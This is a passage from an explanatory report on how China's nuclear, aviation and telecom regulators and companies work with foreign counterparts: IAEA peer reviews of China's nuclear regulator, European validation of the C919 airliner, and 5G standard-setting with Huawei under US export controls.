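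The convention requires countries to report and answer questions, but it sets no penalties. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors towards the standards for new ones. The United States opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### How a regulatory review works

The IAEA reviews national regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which carried out 149 missions between 2006 and 2024. IAEA's *IRRS home* describes the procedure:

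1. The government asks for a review, usually two or three years ahead. It may exclude particular agencies or facilities but should justify doing so.
2. The regulator assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. It answers questionnaires based on the standards, attaches evidence and drafts an action plan.
3. The IAEA recruits the team, typically 12 to 21 people and mostly regulators from other countries. It consults the host to avoid conflicts of interest.
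4. The team spends 9 to 15 days in the country. It reads documents, interviews officials and watches the regulator at work, including at the sites it regulates.
5. The team drafts its findings, and the host comments on them and corrects errors of fact.
6. The IAEA sends the government a final report some months later and encourages it to publish.
7. A second team returns, ideally two to four years after the first, to check what has changed.

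A recommendation must relate to a named Safety Requirement. In 2010, for example, the team in China recommended more money and staff for the regulator, citing the requirement that a government give its regulator the competence and resources it needs. A suggestion is milder and generally draws on the Safety Guides. Teams also record good practices for other countries to copy.

The IAEA (2010) described the China mission as "not an inspection, nor an audit". A reviewer at a power station mainly observes how the national inspectors work, and cannot order repairs or impose fines. The team issues no certificate, and no other government promises to accept the regulator's decisions. European Union members have less choice about taking part, because they are legally required to complete a peer review every ten years, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*.

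### The three missions to China

China's nuclear regulator is the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), part of the environment ministry. A 22-member IAEA team reviewed it in July 2010. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) lists 17 regulators from 15 countries, four IAEA staff and an administrative assistant. Britain's chief nuclear inspector led the team, and members visited a power station, a fuel plant, a hospital and several other sites.

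The follow-up mission took place six years later, in August and September 2016, with 11 regulators from ten countries under a Canadian leader. Five of the 11 had also been on the first mission. The team recommended another full review within ten years of the first, but that did not take place until June and July 2025. The 2025 team had 24 members, including 20 regulators from 17 countries. Mark Foy, a former British chief nuclear inspector, led it, and its Russian, American and British members worked together.

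| Issue | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors operating and under construction | 11 and 28 | 32 and 24 | 59 and 32 |
| Nuclear safety law | Team urges China to pass one | Still a draft | In force since 2018 |
| Independence | Team finds no problem with reporting lines | Team wants it written into law | Team calls the regulator independent |
| Staff | About 490, too few | About 1,020, adequate | Must keep pace with the industry |
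| Rules in step with IAEA standards | Team asks for revisions | Some revisions unfinished | Team asks for a better updating process |

The safety law took longest. In 2010 China's nuclear rules were based heavily on IAEA standards but scattered across many documents of different legal rank. The regulator expected a law to consolidate them within three years. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) records that the draft was still waiting for the legislature, so the team left the recommendation open. The legislature passed the law in September 2017, and it took effect the following January. It makes operators fully responsible for safety and includes independent regulation among its principles. The 2010 team had also wanted progress on a broader atomic energy law, which China passed only in September 2025.

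The first team checked the NNSA's independence and found nobody in its chain of command who also promoted nuclear power. It did find a problem with China's link to the IAEA, which ran through the China Atomic Energy Authority, an advocate for the industry. The authority also reported Chinese reactor incidents to the international database without input from the NNSA. By 2016 the NNSA had its own staff at China's mission in Vienna and could upload incidents itself, but the authority still led the mission. The 2016 team called this arrangement "not optimal" but closed the earlier suggestion.

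Independence requires more than a separate reporting line. China's main reactor operators are state-owned, and the government that wants more reactors also appoints the head of the regulator. France has a state-owned operator too, so state ownership alone does not show that a regulator lacks independence. Better evidence would be a case in which the NNSA delayed a reactor that senior leaders wanted quickly, but reviewers are unlikely to find one during a two-week visit.

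In 2010 the regulator had 59 people at headquarters, about 200 in regional offices and about 230 in its technical centre. By 2016 it had 85, 331 and 600. The number of staff per reactor, counting those under construction, rose from about 12.5 to 18, but the number per operating reactor fell from about 44 to 32. To keep 18 for each of the 91 reactors that China was running or building in 2025, the regulator would need about 1,650 people. The staff shortage was one of two policy issues that the 2025 team discussed with its hosts, according to the IAEA (2025). The other was the effect of AI on regulation, and the team praised the NNSA's use of AI tools in its own work.

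China has also had trouble keeping its rules current. The first team found that officials sometimes delayed a national rule because they expected the IAEA to revise the corresponding standard. In 2016 the regulations for research reactors and fuel plants still did not fully match IAEA requirements. The 2025 team recommended a better process for aligning rules and guides with the latest standards, so the problem had persisted despite individual revisions.

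The first mission made 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions. By 2016 the second team considered 62 of these 79 items done and closed another nine because it was confident that China would finish them, which left eight open. The closure rate was therefore 90%, or 78% without those nine. The IAEA puts the average for follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 at just under 85%, but the items vary so much between countries that the comparison means little.

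### Whether invited reviews flatter the host

Reviewers are likely to show some courtesy to a government that invites them, helps to choose them and comments on their draft. In 2016 the Chinese hosts sent written comments two days before the mission ended, sat in on a discussion of the report and went through the executive summary with the team on the last evening. Reviewers also know that their own regulators may be reviewed next. Britain, for instance, hosted a follow-up mission in January 2024, recorded in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024).

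Japan's experience strengthens the objection. An IAEA team reviewed the Japanese regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent, although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team did suggest making the separation clearer in law, but too gently for anybody to feel obliged to act. After Fukushima, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulator had been far too close to the industry.

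The 2016 review of China was also lenient in places. The team closed the recommendation on writing operators' responsibility into law because the draft law contained it. But the team had seen only the 2013 version, and relied on an assurance that the current draft, which was not public, kept the provision. It also repeated figures that showed faster growth in staff than the first team's did. The IAEA report gives the 2010 numbers as 100 in the regional offices and 162 in the technical centre, well below those the first team recorded. On those figures the total workforce more than tripled, rather than roughly doubling as the first team's figures imply. The two reports may have counted staff at different dates or in different ways.

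The reviewers held firm on other points. The NNSA told the 2016 team that it had improved coordination with the health authorities on protecting workers from radiation. But at an irradiation plant, team members learned that a third agency had recently taken over some of the same duties and was not coordinating with the NNSA at all. The team left both findings on the subject open. It also refused to accept a collection of short-term plans as a national strategy for radioactive waste, and asked who would monitor a closed waste site if its operator ceased to exist.

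China made most of the changes, but it would have made some of them without the reviews. The government had already approved the increases to 331 and 600 staff when the first team arrived. The Fukushima accident happened eight months after the mission, and the 2016 report attributes the regulator's reorganisation partly to the accident and partly to the industry's growth.

The reviews probably helped indirectly, by adding a foreign team's endorsement to the regulator's case for government support. Many of the 2010 recommendations were for the government to give the regulator things it already wanted, such as more staff, better pay and a stronger legal position. The IAEA team understood that the environment ministry had agreed on the need to restructure the NNSA but had not yet taken the proposal to the State Council, China's cabinet. The prospect of such an endorsement gives a regulator a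 good reason to invite a review, provided that most of the criticism is directed at others.

A foreign government therefore learns more from the list of unfinished items than from the praise. The 2025 team leader called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted", but the trade publication World Nuclear News highlighted the concern about staff in *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

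### Britain's assessment of a Chinese reactor

Regulators have also worked together on particular reactor designs. The first American AP1000 and the first French EPR to generate electricity both did so in China in 2018. American and French regulators exchanged inspectors with the NNSA to observe inspections during construction and commissioning, so each side could learn from the other's work without having to accept its conclusions.

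China General Nuclear (CGN), a Chinese state-owned company, wanted to build its HPR1000 reactor at Bradwell in Essex, with the French company EDF as minority partner. The plan was part of a 2015 deal in which CGN also invested in two EDF projects, Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. In January 2017 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency began a generic design assessment, which examines a reactor design before anybody applies to build it on a particular site.

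The regulators assessed the safety case themselves rather than relying on the NNSA's approval of the same design in China. They worked in four steps of increasing detail, asking the companies for evidence and charging them for the work. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting Chinese or IAEA standards would not have been enough. The developer had to consider further safety measures and justify any it left out. Both regulators accepted the design in February 2022, after five years. Foy, who later led the mission to China, was then the chief nuclear inspector. In terms of the four levels, Britain used Chinese design data but made its own judgement and decision.

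Approval did not permit construction, which would have needed a site licence, environmental permits and planning consent, and nobody has started building an HPR1000 at Bradwell. By the time the design was approved, CGN's political position had worsened. In 2016 a new British government paused Hinkley Point C before approving it with tighter controls on ownership. In 2019 the United States put CGN on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and accused it of seeking American nuclear technology for military use. In November 2022, nine months after the design approval, the British government bought CGN out of Sizewell C. CGN kept its stake in Hinkley Point C but later stopped contributing to the rising costs, so its share shrank.

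The regulators assessed whether the reactor was safe to run, while ministers considered whether it would give a foreign state influence over Britain's electricity supply. A safe reactor could still do that, and safety analysis could not resolve concerns about who owned CGN. The two questions do overlap. A power station may need parts, software and engineering advice from its designer for sixty years, so a breakdown in relations could eventually become a safety problem. Five years of technical work did not secure CGN a site in Britain, but the company can still cite the British approval when it offers the reactor to other countries.

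## Aircraft certification under ICAO rules and bilateral agreements

Britain had no duty to accept China's approval of the HPR1000 reactor, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 likewise leaves each country free to judge a new aircraft design for itself. Almost every country belongs to the convention, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, but it covers individual aircraft, not designs. European regulators can therefore make their own assessment of China's C919, a single-aisle airliner meant to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. They are still examining it, although it has carried passengers since 2023.

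### What Article 33 covers

The country that registers an aircraft issues its certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that the individual aircraft is fit to fly. A type certificate approves the design that every aircraft of a model shares. The designer's home country issues the first one, and other countries may then issue their own.

Air China began daily C919 flights from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar in August 2026, according to *Beyond Western Validation*, a consultancy's analysis (Wu, 2026). Mongolia must recognise the Chinese airworthiness certificates of these aircraft, provided China's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. But if a Mongolian airline bought a C919 and registered it in Mongolia, Mongolia would have to decide whether to accept the design before issuing its own certificate.

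The minimum standards are in Annex 8 to the convention, published as ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022). Its foreword says the rules on type certificates "are not part of" the minimum standards that trigger recognition under Article 33. The annex lets a second country issue its own type certificate, but only on satisfactory evidence that the design meets the requirements.

The standards are also too general to settle whether a design is safe. ICAO's first version, in 1949, was meant to support common categories of aircraft, but governments could not agree on performance, such as how well an aircraft must climb. ICAO dropped the categories in 1956 and wrote broad standards, illustrated by detailed examples. A country whose code fell appreciably below an example would violate the standard. Experts then produced almost no new examples, and by 1970 most dated from 1957. ICAO blamed the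 examples' semi-binding status for this and in 1972 replaced them with guidance that countries may ignore. Annex 8 now sets out "the objectives rather than the means", and each country must write a detailed code or adopt another country's.

In practice, China and the West have similar detailed codes. Transportation Today's *FAA, China recognize each other's regulation systems* notes that China has adopted most of the American regulations since 2005. The two sides therefore largely share the test method, but how well China's regulator applies it remains in doubt.

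### What ICAO's audits measure

ICAO audits how well each member oversees aviation, through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. These audits apply to every member, unlike the nuclear reviews, which need an invitation. Each audit produces a score for "effective implementation", the share of ICAO's requirements that the country has put into practice.

In *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a paper for ICAO's assembly, South Africa argued that countries should recognise the certificates of any country with an equal or better rating. It complained that countries still make foreign companies obtain a second, near-identical approval even when the companies' home regulators meet the standards. It also said that existing recognition agreements usually favour developed countries.

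The complaint about unequal agreements is fair, but the proposed remedy would not work well for new airliners. An audit score covers a country's whole aviation system, including pilot licensing, airports and air traffic control. A country could score very well without ever having certified an airliner, because most countries buy their airliners from abroad. A country also takes on more risk when it registers an aircraft type than when it admits a visiting aircraft for a few hours. It becomes responsible for keeping the registered aircraft safe for decades and will need help from the designer and the designer's regulator whenever a fault appears. That is a good reason to want direct evidence that the other regulator is competent, which countries usually obtain through bilateral agreements.

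### How regulators certify and validate a design

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in four phases. It follows the same phases for validation, in which it reviews a design that a foreign regulator has certified.

| Phase | First certification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certification basis | The regulator studies the design and fixes the list of rules it must meet | The second regulator applies its own rules and looks for differences |
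| 2. Certification programme | Regulator and manufacturer agree how to prove each point | The second regulator chooses what to examine itself |
| 3. Showing compliance | The manufacturer runs tests and calculations, and the regulator checks them | The second regulator checks the chosen items and relies on the first regulator for the rest |
| 4. Closure | The regulator issues the type certificate | The second regulator issues its own certificate |

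The certification basis requires an aircraft's wing to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for three seconds, without failing. The manufacturer bends a test wing to that load and reports the result. The regulator, which may have watched the test, then makes a finding, a formal judgement that the design meets the requirement. A certification involves a very large number of findings, and many are harder to check than the strength of a wing. For example, an engineer may have to judge whether a manufacturer has thought of every way a computer could misread a faulty sensor.

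The written rules are never complete, so the regulator adds a special condition when a design has a novel feature they do not cover. Annex 8 also requires a country to withhold approval if it knows or suspects that an aircraft has a dangerous feature that the rules do not address. A second regulator that relies on the first one's finding is therefore relying on its judgement about such dangers as well as its measurements.

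### How much the second regulator checks again

The EU and China signed their aviation safety agreement in May 2019, and it took effect in September 2020. Under the text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018), how much the validating regulator checks a product depends mainly on the certifying regulator's record, the validating regulator's experience of working with it, the design and its manufacturer, and each side's assessments of the other. The first time a regulator validates a category of product, it also examines how the certifying regulator works.

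The agreement limits this checking. The second regulator must use the other side's tests and evaluations as far as practicable and may not ask more of a foreign aircraft than of a similar domestic one. It must issue the certificate once it has resolved its questions and the paperwork is complete, but there is no deadline for resolving those questions.

Reliance is also unequal. Each side automatically accepts minor changes that the other has approved. China also automatically accepts many major changes that Europe has approved, while Europe requires validation of every major change approved by China. The agreement states that levels of reliance will differ "during a transitional period" but does not specify when that period ends.

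The United States has a similar system. FAA (2018), a set of answers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its 2017 agreement with the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), lists 15 criteria that can trigger a technical review. If an application meets any of them, the second regulator reviews the relevant parts. Otherwise, it approves the application within 35 working days of receiving the full file and the fee. The first product of its type gets a full technical validation, which has no set length.

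Some of the criteria refer to *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), which the FAA drew up just after the agreement. It lists the rules on which the FAA wants more confidence in China's regulator. For airliners, the list covered every rule on electrical wiring and all but 24 of the rules on design and construction. Most of those 24 concern the cabin and cargo hold, including seats, emergency exits and fire protection. The two governments had formally recognised each other's systems, but the FAA still intended to recheck most of the aircraft.

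### The FAA and the ARJ21

The FAA had already spent years observing the CAAC's work. The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) was developing a regional jet, the ARJ21, and around the start of 2010 the FAA prepared to observe its Chinese certification, a practice called shadow certification. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the FAA would assess the CAAC's ability to evaluate the jet. If the CAAC passed, COMAC could apply for an American certificate.

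A shadow certification therefore tests the regulator. The FAA describes its role as more passive than in a validation, because it only watches the other authority apply its domestic rules. This can reveal more than reading finished reports, since an observer sees which questions the officials ask and whether they accept a weak answer. But the FAA has to work at the pace of the domestic programme, and the ARJ21 was very late. The original plan was for it to enter service in early 2007, but China did not issue the type certificate until 30 December 2014, after what AIN's *China Awards Type Certification of ARJ21 Regional Airliner* (2014) called a 12-year effort.

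The ARJ21, since renamed the C909, never received an FAA certificate, but the two regulators did reach their 2017 agreement, which lets either country submit any type of aircraft for validation. Transportation Today called the agreement largely symbolic, though it quoted the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia as calling it "diplomatically important". COMAC has not used the agreement for the C919. According to Business Recorder, the head of EASA said in April 2025 that COMAC was not seeking American approval.

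### Europe and the C919

Fortune (2024) reported that COMAC sought European approval of the C919 in 2019 and restarted its bid in November 2023 after the pandemic interrupted the work. China had certified the aircraft in September 2022. COMAC hoped for a European certificate in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, ruled this out and estimated that certification would take three to six more years, which would mean 2028 to 2031.

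Two EASA test pilots flew the C919 in Shanghai in November 2025, and EASA confirmed the flights in January 2026. Air Data News, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the pilots had found only minor issues. EASA then kept technicians and pilots in the city almost permanently. COMAC and its airline customers gave them maintenance and inspection records from aircraft in service. By June the oldest C919s were due for their first deep maintenance checks. In *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, Chen (2026) expected these checks to provide evidence of long-term durability.

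By July 2026 the flight tests were nearing their end. They had included deliberate stalls to check how the aircraft behaves when its wings lose lift. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the pilots had found no major hardware risks but that certification was not imminent. Flight testing belongs to the third of EASA's four phases. Good flight results also leave much of the certification undecided, because test pilots cannot safely try every combination of failures and EASA has to judge many of them from analysis. In November 2026 Wu still described Western validation as a multi-year process.

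### Countries that accept Chinese certificates

Most countries require their airlines to fly aircraft types that EASA, the FAA or another major regulator has approved. China has therefore sought acceptance of its aircraft one country at a time, mainly for the C909.

| Place | What it has accepted or agreed |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Approved the C909 for a local airline after evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights |
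| Laos | Issued a certificate accepting the type before C909 flights began in April 2025 |
| Vietnam | Allows Chinese-certified aircraft; two C909s fly there with Chinese crews and maintenance |
| Brunei | Accepted the C909's airworthiness |
| Cambodia | Signed a cooperation memorandum in July 2026, when its airline agreed to buy 20 C909s |
| Thailand | Signed a memorandum in November 2026 on accepting products the CAAC has approved |

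Hong Kong and Macau also accept the CAAC's type certificates, under an arrangement published by HKCAD, Hong Kong's aviation department.

A country can accept a Chinese certificate and still check something for itself, as Indonesia did. Its proving flights tested whether the airline could operate the jet safely, which is much easier to establish than whether the design is sound. Indonesia relied heavily on the CAAC for the design. By Wu's count, the C909s flying in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam had carried more than 700,000 passengers by November 2026, though there were only nine of them.

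No foreign airline flies the C919 yet. Chen's *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (2026) reports that an executive of the airline's parent company said Western certification would improve the aircraft's chances. Leasing companies outside China have also said they want EASA's approval first. A lessor must be able to move an aircraft to another country when a customer goes bankrupt, which is difficult if only a few countries will register it.

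### When regulators stopped relying on the FAA

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it 19 days later. Two of the jets later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

China was the first country to order its airlines to stop flying the MAX, the day after the second crash. The FAA at first said it had no basis for doing the same.

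| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

China's decision to ground the aircraft was at least a reasonable reading of the evidence, since Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU all did the same the next day. Its motives had come under suspicion because it was in a trade war with the United States. Grounding the aircraft also required far less expertise than certifying it. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off, and a regulator could stop the flights without knowing why. The EU–China agreement preserves this freedom by letting either side act immediately on a reasonable safety risk and explain itself in writing within 15 working days.

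US investigations found that the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the software. EASA checked Boeing's fix itself instead of relying on the FAA. It reviewed the flight controls, sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft and set some conditions that the FAA had not. Canada also did its own review. China took ten months longer than the EU to clear the MAX to fly, and Chinese airlines carried no passengers on it until January 2023. The pandemic had reduced those airlines' need for aircraft, and relations with Washington were poor, so the delay is weak evidence that Chinese engineers had found anything the Europeans missed.

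### Engineering, experience or politics

The C919's expected wait is about normal for a first certification but long for a validation, which is meant to be shorter. Aviacionline's *Paciencia, COMAC* puts the average time to certify an airliner at five to eight years. Guillermet's estimate for the C919 comes to between four and a half and seven and a half years from the restart in November 2023. The FAA certified the Airbus A350 six weeks after EASA did in 2014. On Guillermet's estimate, the C919 will have waited at least five and a half years after its Chinese certificate.

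Little public evidence points to a serious engineering defect. The sources who spoke about the flight tests described only minor problems, and Western regulators had already certified the engine, which an American company and a French company make together. Guillermet's doubts were about China's lack of industrial maturity in building aircraft.

Inexperience explains more of the delay in validating the C919. No large Chinese airliner has been through European validation before, so EASA has to examine the CAAC's methods along with the aircraft. The EU–China agreement allows both regulators to work on a design at once, which can save a manufacturer years, but China finished certifying the C919 while the European work was on hold. EASA started earlier on Russia's Superjet, a smaller airliner. It worked alongside the Russian regulator and certified the aircraft in February 2012, a year after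 Russia did. The 737 MAX crashes have since made regulators more cautious about accepting any other regulator's findings.

Political motives are plausible too, but they do not all favour delay. Airbus would benefit if its new competitor stayed out of Europe. But it also sells many aircraft to China, and NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that slow European approval was said to be holding up those deliveries. Tang's opinion article *EU isn't just selling aircraft to China. It's helping strengthen a competitor* (2026) interprets large Chinese orders for Airbus jets as leverage. If China uses orders this way, EASA faces commercial pressure to approve the C919 as well as to delay it.

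Regulators can also suspend a validation for political reasons. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, EASA suspended the Superjet's certificate to comply with EU sanctions, although the aircraft's design had not changed.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each cause contributes to the C919's delay, because the agreement requires both regulators to keep the manufacturer's technical data confidential. A list of EASA's unresolved questions would make this much clearer. Specific questions that COMAC was answering would suggest that the delay came from ordinary engineering work. But if EASA kept adding questions it had never put to Airbus, COMAC would have grounds to complain under the agreement's rule against asking more of a foreign aircraft than of a domestic one.

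## Writing 5G standards with Huawei under US sanctions

A phone bought in Shanghai will usually work in Chicago or Berlin because phone makers and network operators everywhere follow the same technical specifications, which come from a partnership called 3GPP. These specifications mostly cover how equipment connects, but they also include security features such as encryption. Chinese, American and European engineers draft them together, and continued to do so after the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese company that submits more proposals than any other.

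### How 3GPP writes a specification

3GPP has no legal existence of its own. Its working procedures, 3GPP (2025), describe a collaboration between seven standards bodies, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A company becomes a member of 3GPP by joining one of these bodies. Members act in their own right, so Huawei's engineers formally represent Huawei, not China.

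Work on a new feature usually begins with a study item, in which members compare possible solutions and write a report. To go ahead, they approve a work item, which produces the specifications. Working groups debate written proposals from companies, called contributions. Three larger groups, for the radio network, the core network and the system as a whole, meet every quarter to approve the results. 3GPP collects the specifications into numbered releases and freezes each release on a set date, after which members can correct it but not add features. Release 15 contained the first version of 5G. The specifications have no legal standing until one of the seven partners publishes them as a standard, as IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) explains.

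3GPP's groups try to decide everything by consensus. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. A company with many subsidiaries can hold up to 16 votes in a ballot, but no more than eight through any one partner. A group's leaders should come from different regions where possible. If a country's regulations require a particular option, 3GPP must include it, and the groups should not debate whether it belongs there, which keeps some political disputes out of the meetings.

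### Why companies want a single standard

A single standard makes phones cheaper by spreading design costs over more of them. If a modem chip cost $1 billion to design (an invented figure) and the world bought a billion phones, one standard would add $1 to the cost of each phone. Three incompatible standards would require three designs, raising the average to $3. A single standard also makes it easier for travellers to use their phones abroad. A company whose patented invention becomes part of the standard can collect royalties from everyone who makes compatible equipment. Huawei holds more of these standard-essential patents for 5G than any other company, and Chinese companies together hold a third, according to *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

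Third-generation mobile networks had no shared global standard. Europe and Japan mostly used W-CDMA, many American and South Korean operators used CDMA2000, and China developed TD-SCDMA, partly to avoid paying foreign royalties. In 2009 the Chinese government gave each of the country's three operators a licence for a different standard. China Mobile, the largest, had to use TD-SCDMA, for which few foreign companies made phones. Apple did not sell an iPhone through China Mobile until 2014, after the operator had launched 4G. China gained engineering experience from TD-SCDMA but sold hardly any of the equipment abroad. For 4G, all three camps moved to 3GPP's standard, LTE.

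### The 2016 dispute over error-correcting codes

Even when companies agree to a single standard, they still fight over what goes into it. One of the hardest fights over 5G was about error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a radio message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. The crudest method is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority value. If noise flips 10% of bits, this reduces the error rate to 2.8% but triples the length of the message. Better codes correct far more errors with fewer extra bits.

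Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes date from the 1960s and were already in wide commercial use. The transmitter adds bits so that many small, overlapping groups each contain an even number of ones. If a group arrives with an odd number, at least one of its bits is wrong. The receiver guesses every bit, then revises its guesses over several rounds until every group has an even number of ones. It can check many groups at once, which makes LDPC fast on large blocks of data.

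Polar codes were much newer, invented in 2008 by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan, and Huawei invested heavily in them. In a simple example where each transmission has a 50% chance of getting lost, the transmitter sends two bits, *a* and *b*, using one signal that shows whether they differ and another that contains *b* alone.

- To work out *a*, the receiver needs both signals, so it fails 75% of the time.
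- If it already knows *a*, it can work out *b* from either signal, so it fails only 25% of the time.

The transmitter therefore fixes *a* in advance and puts its data in *b*. Repeating the step with four signals gives four positions with failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many repetitions nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless, and the transmitter puts data only in the good ones. *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023) explains that the share of good positions approaches the channel's capacity, the theoretical limit on how much data it can carry. But the basic decoder works out the bits one after another, which is slow for large blocks.

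At a meeting in August 2016, each proposal had support from companies in more than one country. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel wanted LDPC for user data, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Huawei wanted polar codes, supported by China Mobile, China Unicom and the European operators Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson and LG led a third group that wanted to combine LDPC with turbo codes, which 4G used.

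By the October meeting in Lisbon, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had joined Huawei's side. According to LDPC's supporters, ZTE's own analysis still rated LDPC as easier to build. The third group's paper, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, 2016), warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which nobody had yet used in a commercial product. Delegates chose LDPC for large blocks of data and postponed the other decisions.

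The members settled the dispute in November in Reno, Nevada. WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020) describes a deal reached in the early hours. Signals Research Group, an analyst firm that attended, subtitled its report *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016) "An Eleventh Hour Kumbaya, or Rock-Paper-Scissors". Under the deal, LDPC would protect all user data, and polar codes would protect the control channel, which carries the short instructions that manage the data.

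The split still made engineering sense. *Parity-Check Polar Coding for 5G and Beyond* (2018) reports that on blocks of under 1,000 bits, polar codes gain up to 1 decibel over LDPC and turbo codes, so they can match their reliability with up to about 20% less power. This suits polar codes to control messages, which are short. But the most important comparison for the control channel was with the convolutional code that 4G used there, and the two sides' results conflicted. Ericsson, Nokia and LG reported that the convolutional code did best on messages of 10 to 100 bits, while Huawei's side reported a gain of 1.5 decibels for polar codes.

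The companies also had patents at stake. A search described in ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* found LDPC patents spread evenly across the industry, while Huawei held about 23% of the granted patents on polar codes. Qualcomm, which had argued for LDPC, had the most pending patent applications on polar codes, so it could expect some income from either code.

### How sanctions reached the meetings

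On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, as it did with CGN the same year, so American exports to the company needed a licence. This affected standards meetings because American law treats giving technical information to a foreign company as an export. Published information is exempt, but engineers at 3GPP discuss ideas long before publishing them. An American who explained a draft to a room that included Huawei staff might have been breaking the law.

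Within a week, the department issued a temporary licence for certain dealings with Huawei, including work needed to develop 5G standards in a recognised standards body. In August 2019 it removed the part on standards and published an advisory opinion instead. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that the opinion left companies unsure about preparatory exchanges not intended for publication. Some American companies held back from work that involved Huawei.

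The department then wrote three successive exceptions, each wider than the last:

| Exception | Who may receive the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its affiliates | Low-level technology, for writing or revising a standard in a standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Most organisations on the Entity List | Also low-level software and some encryption, and a wider range of standards work |
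| July 2024 | Anyone, including foreign military users | The same items, now also for work on standards already published |

"Low-level" items are those not on the American control list, or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. The 2022 rule added software because standards groups sometimes need to share it as well as documents. The rule also let companies share some encryption that is more sensitive, because a badly designed standard would make 5G less secure for Americans too.

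The 2022 exception still left out many organisations. According to the notice of the third rule (Federal Register, 2024), the department had added more than 400 entities to the list since June 2020 under provisions the exception did not cover. A company would have had to check the legal status of everyone at a meeting. The 2024 rule removes this need by taking qualifying standards work outside export controls altogether. It took effect immediately, as an interim final rule, while the department collected comments.

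### What the exceptions permit and why Washington made them

An American engineer can now present an uncontrolled radio design at a meeting that Huawei attends, answer Huawei's questions about it, and exchange technical information to check whether equipment conforms to a published standard. She still needs a licence to give Huawei more tightly controlled technology, apart from the listed encryption. The exceptions cover only technology and software, not chips, and they do not let her help Huawei build a product. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release on the first rule, *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage in Tech*, limits disclosures to "legitimate standards development contexts only, and not for commercial purposes". Wiley's note on the second rule, *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities* (2022), adds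 that one-to-one technical talks outside standards work will probably need a licence.

The US government made the exceptions because its sanctions were weakening American companies in meetings that Huawei still attended. If the Americans stayed away, 3GPP would finish the standard without them, and they would have to build to a design that others had chosen. The department concluded that the danger of giving up influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. That risk was modest because members intend to publish the standard, so Huawei would eventually be able to read most of the material.

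The evidence of harm came largely from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules. The department received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 exception. One organisation expected its lawyers to bar it from any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that large listed companies, once shut out, might write competing standards and not disclose security flaws they found. The department also reported that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. These accounts don't show how much influence the Americans lost. The Americans did not abandon 3GPP, and by December 2024 Wanshi Chen of Qualcomm was chairing its radio group.

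The problem extended beyond telecoms. According to the 2024 notice, the FAA participates in ICAO alongside Russia's aviation regulator, and some ICAO members are subject to American export controls.

The American government never treated writing a standard with Huawei as a reason to trust Huawei's equipment, which it was then keeping out of American networks. 3GPP's members share only the first of the four levels.

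### Whether Chinese companies dominate

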